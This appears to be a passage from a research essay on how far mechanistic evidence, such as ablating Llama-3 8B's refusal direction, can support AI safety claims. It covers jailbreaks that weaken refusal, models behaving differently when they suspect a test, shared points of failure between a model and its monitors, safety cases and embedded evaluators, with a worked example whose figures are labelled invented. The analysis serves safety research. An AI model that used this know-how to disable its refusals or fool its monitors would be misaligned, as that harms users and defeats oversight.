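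Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which is known as multiple realisability. Whether this weakens a safety claim depends on the claim's scope. Llama-3 8B needed its refusal direction even if other models refuse by other means. But a developer who applies this finding to another model, or to the same model after more training, cannot assume that the direction is still necessary.

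### What an edited model shows about the intact one

The four positions overlap considerably. Greenblatt sees a use for internal methods, Casper and colleagues also want auditors to send queries, and nobody thinks a probe reading is enough by itself. They disagree mainly about three questions that experiments could help settle. The first is whether results from an altered model reliably apply to the unaltered one.

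Self-repair is a good reason to distrust an ablation that changes nothing, but it can't explain an effect as large as the one in Llama-3 8B. Google DeepMind therefore goes too far in listing self-repair among the obstacles to reverse-engineering on the grounds that "we can't get clean info from causal interventions". The main alternative explanation for a large effect is that the edit pushed the model into an abnormal state. That explanation could still apply to the safety heads, because only one way of disabling them worked.

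The best evidence that an edit can reveal something about a model's ordinary operation comes from FlipAttack, a jailbreak that reverses the order of words. The attack stopped the unedited model from refusing, and restoring the model's refusal direction made it refuse again.

People who trust ablations should become more doubtful if the model still refuses harmful requests after its safety heads' outputs are replaced with their outputs on harmless ones. A successful forecast should convince people who distrust ablations. Researchers could measure how much each of 50 new jailbreaks weakens the refusal direction, record which ones they expect to succeed, and only then read the model's replies. If the forecasts were accurate, and restoring the direction brought the refusals back, it would be hard to argue that the ablation result was only an artefact.

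### Whether tests can cover deployment

Developers would have little need to know why a model behaves well if they could test it in every situation that matters. Tang and colleagues show that careful behavioural testing alone can separate a model's skill from its judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same score on ordinary phone tasks (53.0% and 52.8%, though the scoring was more lenient for Opus). When the models did something relevant at a risky moment, Opus chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%.

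Sonnet 4.5 is the harder case, because the tests may differ from real work in how often the model suspects a test, which affects its behaviour. Anthropic's readouts from Mythos Preview also showed suspicion of a test far more often in simulated conversations than in real coding work. More honeypots of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how the model acts when it suspects a test, without making the tests more like real work.

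A comparison with real use could show which side is right. Before releasing a model, a developer would rank several kinds of misconduct by how often they occurred in ordinary tests, and again by how often they occurred with the model's suspicion inhibited. After release, the developer would count the same kinds of misconduct in real transcripts. Rankings are safer to compare than rates, because honeypots encourage misconduct far more than normal work does. If the ordinary tests predicted the real ranking better for several models in a row, Casper and colleagues' warning would be much weaker for this kind of risk. If the inhibited tests predicted it better, and tests that inhibited unrelated vectors did not, developers would have good reason to examine a model's internals even after a perfect test result.

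### Whether a mechanism survives further training

Developers keep training their models, and their customers may train them too. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Retraining weakens behavioural evidence as much as mechanistic evidence, since a refusal rate measured beforehand no longer describes the model.

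After fail-closed training, removing the original refusal direction no longer made Llama3-8B give harmful answers, so training can end a model's dependence on a component. But the internal signal of harm is present before models learn to refuse, and it barely changes when further training makes them accept harmful instructions. Recognition of harm may therefore be fairly stable, while its connection to refusal is easier to alter.

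To test this, researchers could take 20 versions of Llama-3 8B that were trained further for ordinary purposes, such as medical or legal work, and still refuse harmful requests. They would remove the original refusal direction from each version, then repeat the test with a direction computed from that version's own activations.

If removing the original direction still stopped nearly all refusals, the mechanism would still be in place, and a developer could keep monitoring the same direction. If only removing the new directions had that effect, the method would still work but the original finding would no longer hold, so developers would have to repeat the search after each round of training. If neither stopped refusals, and removing several directions together also failed, the doubt about whether models have stable parts would be justified for this family of models.

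## Stating a safety claim and supporting it with both kinds of evidence

A developer who writes only "refusal depends on component C" leaves out which requests the claim covers, how the experimenter removed C and how many refusals disappeared, so two people can accept the claim and still expect different behaviour from the model. In 2026, researchers proposed several standards for making such claims more precise.

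### Three proposed standards

Mechanistic Validity is a framework for judging claims that a component carries out a particular computation in a particular model. Its website names no author and dates the latest update to May 2026. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out five grades:

| Grade | Main evidence required, in addition to the grades above it |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim and at least one measurement |
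| Causally suggestive | Removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing a random one of equal size |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is also sufficient and specific, and the result repeats |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new kinds of prompt or another model size |
| Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every part does, and a numerical prediction made in advance came true |

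A claim's weakest kind of evidence limits its grade. A probe result without an intervention stays at "proposed", and proof of necessity alone reaches "causally suggestive" at best. *Criterion I1 — Necessity* also requires at least 30 to 50 prompts, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely. If 30 of 40 refusals depend on a component, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%.

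The Mechanistic Validity website does not apply its rules consistently. Its page on necessity requires two ablation methods to establish necessity, while *Verdict Anatomy* lists two methods only from the third grade upwards. *Verdict Tier 3* gives a sample verdict on three attention heads in GPT-2 Small that help the model complete a sentence with the right person's name. The sample awards the third grade partly because the heads recover 87% of the behaviour, but it doesn't specify the value that replaced the rest of the model's outputs, which the same page requires. The omission matters because the page cites later work in which recovery for the circuit containing these heads fell below 50% under resampling.

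The grades also work badly for models with backup mechanisms. A claim cannot rise above "proposed", the lowest grade, without evidence of necessity. The three directions that could each cause refusals in Coalson and Hong's fail-closed model would therefore stay at that grade, because they were not necessary for refusal.

Lin and Liu propose a rule about reporting, which they borrow from economics. A paper on model internals would have to:

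1. State in the abstract whether it claims a cause or only an association.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions behind the claim in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, analyse how the conclusion would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

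In Lin and Liu's audit of ten papers, none ran a test that could have refuted an assumption, and three partly analysed how their results would change. The larger audit of 30 papers suggests that the rule might be hard to enforce, because two people who read the same abstracts agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, because a dedicated section would be easy to recognise. But reviewers would still have to judge whether the section had any substance, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that it could become boilerplate.

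*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) focuses on the control experiment. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh investigated whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's opinion.

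In the strongest of the three cases, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that very accurately predicted which option the expert had named. Editing the activations along it affected the explanation more than editing along a random direction did. Eftekharizadeh then shuffled the labels for the expert's choice and repeated the procedure. The resulting direction could not represent that choice, yet it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, a problem that the random control alone would not have revealed.

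Eftekharizadeh measures the problem with a ratio:

share reproduced = size of the control direction's effect / size of the tested direction's effect

Eftekharizadeh required the upper end of the ratio's 95% interval to be below 0.5, and fixed this rule before opening the test data. If a model fails the test, the claim is only "not established", because the model might use the information by another route. A fourth model passed on one measure. Eftekharizadeh kept that result but reported that the compared edits differed in size, which weakens the result.

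For the refusal direction, the equivalent control would be to shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels among the instructions, recompute the candidate directions, and select the best one by the same rules. If removing that direction also stopped many refusals, much of the original effect would come from searching for the best candidate.

The standards expose different gaps in the evidence for the refusal direction. Mechanistic Validity tests sufficiency with the component working alone or with minimal support, so adding the direction to an otherwise intact model would not meet its third grade. Lin and Liu would want a written assumption that removing the direction does not make the model use a route it normally leaves unused. An author could satisfy them without a new experiment, by stating what would count against that assumption. Their rule therefore takes the least work to follow, but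 it also adds the least evidence. Eftekharizadeh's control takes more work and could overturn the result.

No conference, developer or regulator is known to have adopted any of the three. Lin and Liu propose that the major machine-learning conferences add theirs to submission checklists. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies the website's own framework to a published circuit. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field still has no standard system for auditing experiments. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly correct, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

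### A combined procedure

These standards say little about how to test a model's behaviour, which a safety claim also needs. A procedure that covers both kinds of evidence has seven steps:

1. State the claim, its conditions and the results that would refute it.
2. Measure behaviour, and count safe, harmful and irrelevant replies separately.
3. Remove the component using several replacement values, and compare the results with controls.
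4. Remove the component together with possible backups.
5. Check unrelated abilities.
6. Predict how the model will behave on new inputs, then test the prediction.
7. Repeat the tests after further training.

Consider a customer-service chatbot whose developer suspects that refusals depend on a direction C. All the figures in this example are invented.

Before running any test, the developer writes down the claim that, in version 3 of the chatbot with its standard instructions, removing C will produce harmful answers to at least 70% of the plainly worded English requests that the intact model refuses. The claim fails if any replacement value gives a lower figure, or if a control direction produces more than half of C's effect. The developer sets these limits and names C in advance to avoid choosing limits that suit the results or picking the best of many candidates afterwards.

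The developer then gives the intact model 400 harmful requests. It refuses 380, gives harmful answers to 12 and writes something irrelevant or garbled for 8. Irrelevant or garbled responses matter more once the experiment starts to damage the model.

Next, the developer removes C and reruns the 380 requests that the intact model refused:

| Intervention | Refuses | Harmful answer | Irrelevant or garbled |
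|---|---|---|---|
| C set to zero | 40 | 290 | 50 |
| C set to its average on harmless requests | 61 | 304 | 15 |
| C resampled from harmless requests | 68 | 300 | 12 |
| Random direction, edit of equal size | 372 | 4 | 4 |
| Direction from shuffled labels, edit of equal size | 365 | 11 | 4 |

Setting C to zero removes 340 of the 380 refusals (89%), but 50 of the new replies are garbled, so only 290 (76%) are harmful answers. The other two replacement values give 80% and 79%, so the result hardly depends on which value is used. The direction from shuffled labels produces harmful answers to only 3% of the requests, far less than half of C's effect.

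The lowest figure, 76%, has a 95% range of about 72% to 80%, which is entirely above the 70% limit. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) calculates such ranges more formally by treating both the prompt and the intervention as samples. In its tests on small networks, the results were sensitive to how the experimenter chose the interventions. The developer should therefore report the figure for each replacement value, since an average could hide a large difference between them.

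Under resampling, 68 refusals remain after C is removed. The developer searches the altered model for their cause and finds a second component, D. Removing D alone yields harmful answers to 6 of the 380 requests, removing C alone yields 300, and removing both yields 360. Removing a random pair of components yields 9. Removing C and D together yields 54 more harmful answers than the two separate removals combined, so D acts as a backup for C on at least 54 requests.

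To check for wider damage, the developer tests general knowledge, which falls from 66% to 65% without C. The developer also tests abilities that might share C's machinery, such as correcting a false statement in a user's question, which Qwen3.5-2B lost the ability to do in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The developer's model corrects such statements 80% of the time with C and 77% without it.

The developer now predicts that removing C will also undo at least 70% of refusals on three new sets of requests. The results are 78% on new topics, 74% in Spanish, and 20% on requests hidden inside stories. The prediction fails for the stories, so the claim can't cover them. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, similarly requires researchers to register a prediction and then test it blind on models they have not yet used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs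 a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that people may extend an interpretation beyond the evidence for it. Writing down a prediction in advance exposes this mistake quickly.

Finally, the developer trains version 3.1 to answer medical questions and repeats the experiment. Removing the old direction undoes only 35% of refusals, but removing a direction recomputed from version 3.1 undoes 79%. The new version still relies on a single direction for most refusals, but that direction has changed, and without repeating the experiment the developer would have kept monitoring the old one.

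The original sentence can now become a bounded statement:

> In version 3 with its standard instructions, removing C produced harmful answers to 76–80% of 380 plainly worded English requests that the intact model refused. Removing a control direction derived from shuffled labels did so for 3%. A second component, D, backs up C on at least 54 of these requests. The claim does not cover later versions of the model or requests hidden in stories.

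Other results would have weakened the claim in different ways:

| Result | What the developer could still claim |
|---|---|
| Setting C to zero undoes 76% of refusals, but resampling undoes 8% | Zeroing C disrupts refusals, but the model may not need C's normal signal |
| The direction from shuffled labels undoes 50% | Dependence on C is not established, because the search itself may explain most of the effect |
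| Most replies without C are garbled | The edit damages the model, which reveals little about refusal |
| Without C, the model also stops correcting false statements | Refusals need C, but C is not specific to refusal |
| Removing C undoes 5% of refusals, and removing C and D together undoes 95% | Most refusals need at least one of C and D, but few need C in particular |

In the last case, the claim about C is weaker but the model is better protected, because it would still refuse if it lost either component.

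### Where a necessity claim fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Engineers now also use safety cases for cars, healthcare and tall buildings. A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones and explains why the evidence supports each. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI because it attaches evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it.

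Part of a safety case for the invented chatbot might look like this:

```
Version 3 is acceptably safe for customer service
 |
 +-- It rarely gives harmful answers
 |     Evidence: 12 harmful answers to 400 harmful requests
 |
 +-- The developer will notice if refusals weaken
 |     Argument: most refusals depend on C, so the developer monitors C
 |     Evidence: the removal of C, with controls
 |
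 +-- Losing C will not cause serious harm
       Evidence: tests of the other safeguards with C removed
```

The necessity claim supports only the second branch. The first rests on the model's behaviour. The 12 harmful answers are 3% of the total, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% on similar requests, and no intervention on C can improve that figure.

The necessity claim also makes the third branch harder to defend. If most refusals depend on C, then C is a single point of failure, and an attack, a software fault or further training that disables it removes most of the protection. A necessity score near 100% can therefore help a developer decide what to monitor, but it is also evidence that the model is fragile. A low score is reassuring only if the developer has also looked for backups and tested them jointly, because it could equally mean that C never mattered.

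Suppose the chatbot also has an output filter that blocks 90% of harmful answers. With C working, about one of the 12 harmful answers gets past the filter. With C disabled by resampling, the model gives about 312 harmful answers (the original 12 plus the 300 new ones), and about 31 get through. But if the filter is a probe that reads C, disabling C could disable the filter too, and all 312 might reach users. Ordinary tests would not reveal that both safeguards depend on C.

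Tests of necessity matter for developers who rely on several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a "defense in depth" that combines alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. A test of necessity can reveal that several safeguards depend on the same component if the experimenter removes that component and measures every safeguard, including those outside the model that read its activations.

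Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI safety cases lean too heavily on tests of the finished system. They compare AI with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. They want developers to begin a safety case at the start of development and keep revising it until they retire the system. The chatbot's developer would therefore have to revise the second branch when version 3.1 stopped relying on the old direction.

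Greenblatt criticises safety cases for AI and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They share the worry that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a document produced only to approve a decision already made. A necessity claim could easily serve that purpose if a developer reported the effect of removing C under "refusal mechanism verified" and left the third branch empty.

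OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Risk reports and embedded evaluators

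Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can't tell from the rating alone how much Anthropic relied on internal evidence.

Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 suggests a role such evidence can play. Its argument has three claims, which concern prior expectations about the model, the results of the alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. Under the third claim, the report lists "exploratory" work on the model's internals, next to sections on evaluation awareness and on whether written reasoning is faithful. Here, internal evidence helps to show that the behavioural tests are trustworthy. The experiments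 that inhibited several Claude models' suspicion of being tested served the same purpose.

Outsiders can check evidence of this kind only if they have the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It lists evaluation awareness among the reasons such limited access is not enough.

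In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's own researchers can steer its models and remove features from them, so employee-like access could include these interventions, though the phrase does not guarantee it.

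Limits on publication may be as much of an obstacle as limits on access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, a question that does not call for ablations. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR had the right to say so. A similar redaction in a study of refusals might remove the replacement values, the controls or the counts, and readers would then be unable to check the necessity claim.

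OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- Goodfire, a company that specialises in model internals, will "analyze model internals" to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of them.
- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It receives selected models and training checkpoints (versions saved during training), with tools and computing power for independent tests.
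- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can sample replies from checkpoints and design its own experiments to draw out misconduct.

The fourth assessor, Transluce, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Goodfire is the most clearly authorised to work on internals, but "analyze" could mean reading activations, changing them or both. Apollo's "independent testing" is equally vague. METR will sample replies, which is behavioural access. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

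To check the claim about C, an evaluator would need permission to edit the chatbot's activations, not just read them, and to rerun the 380 requests, build new control directions and search for backups the developer missed.
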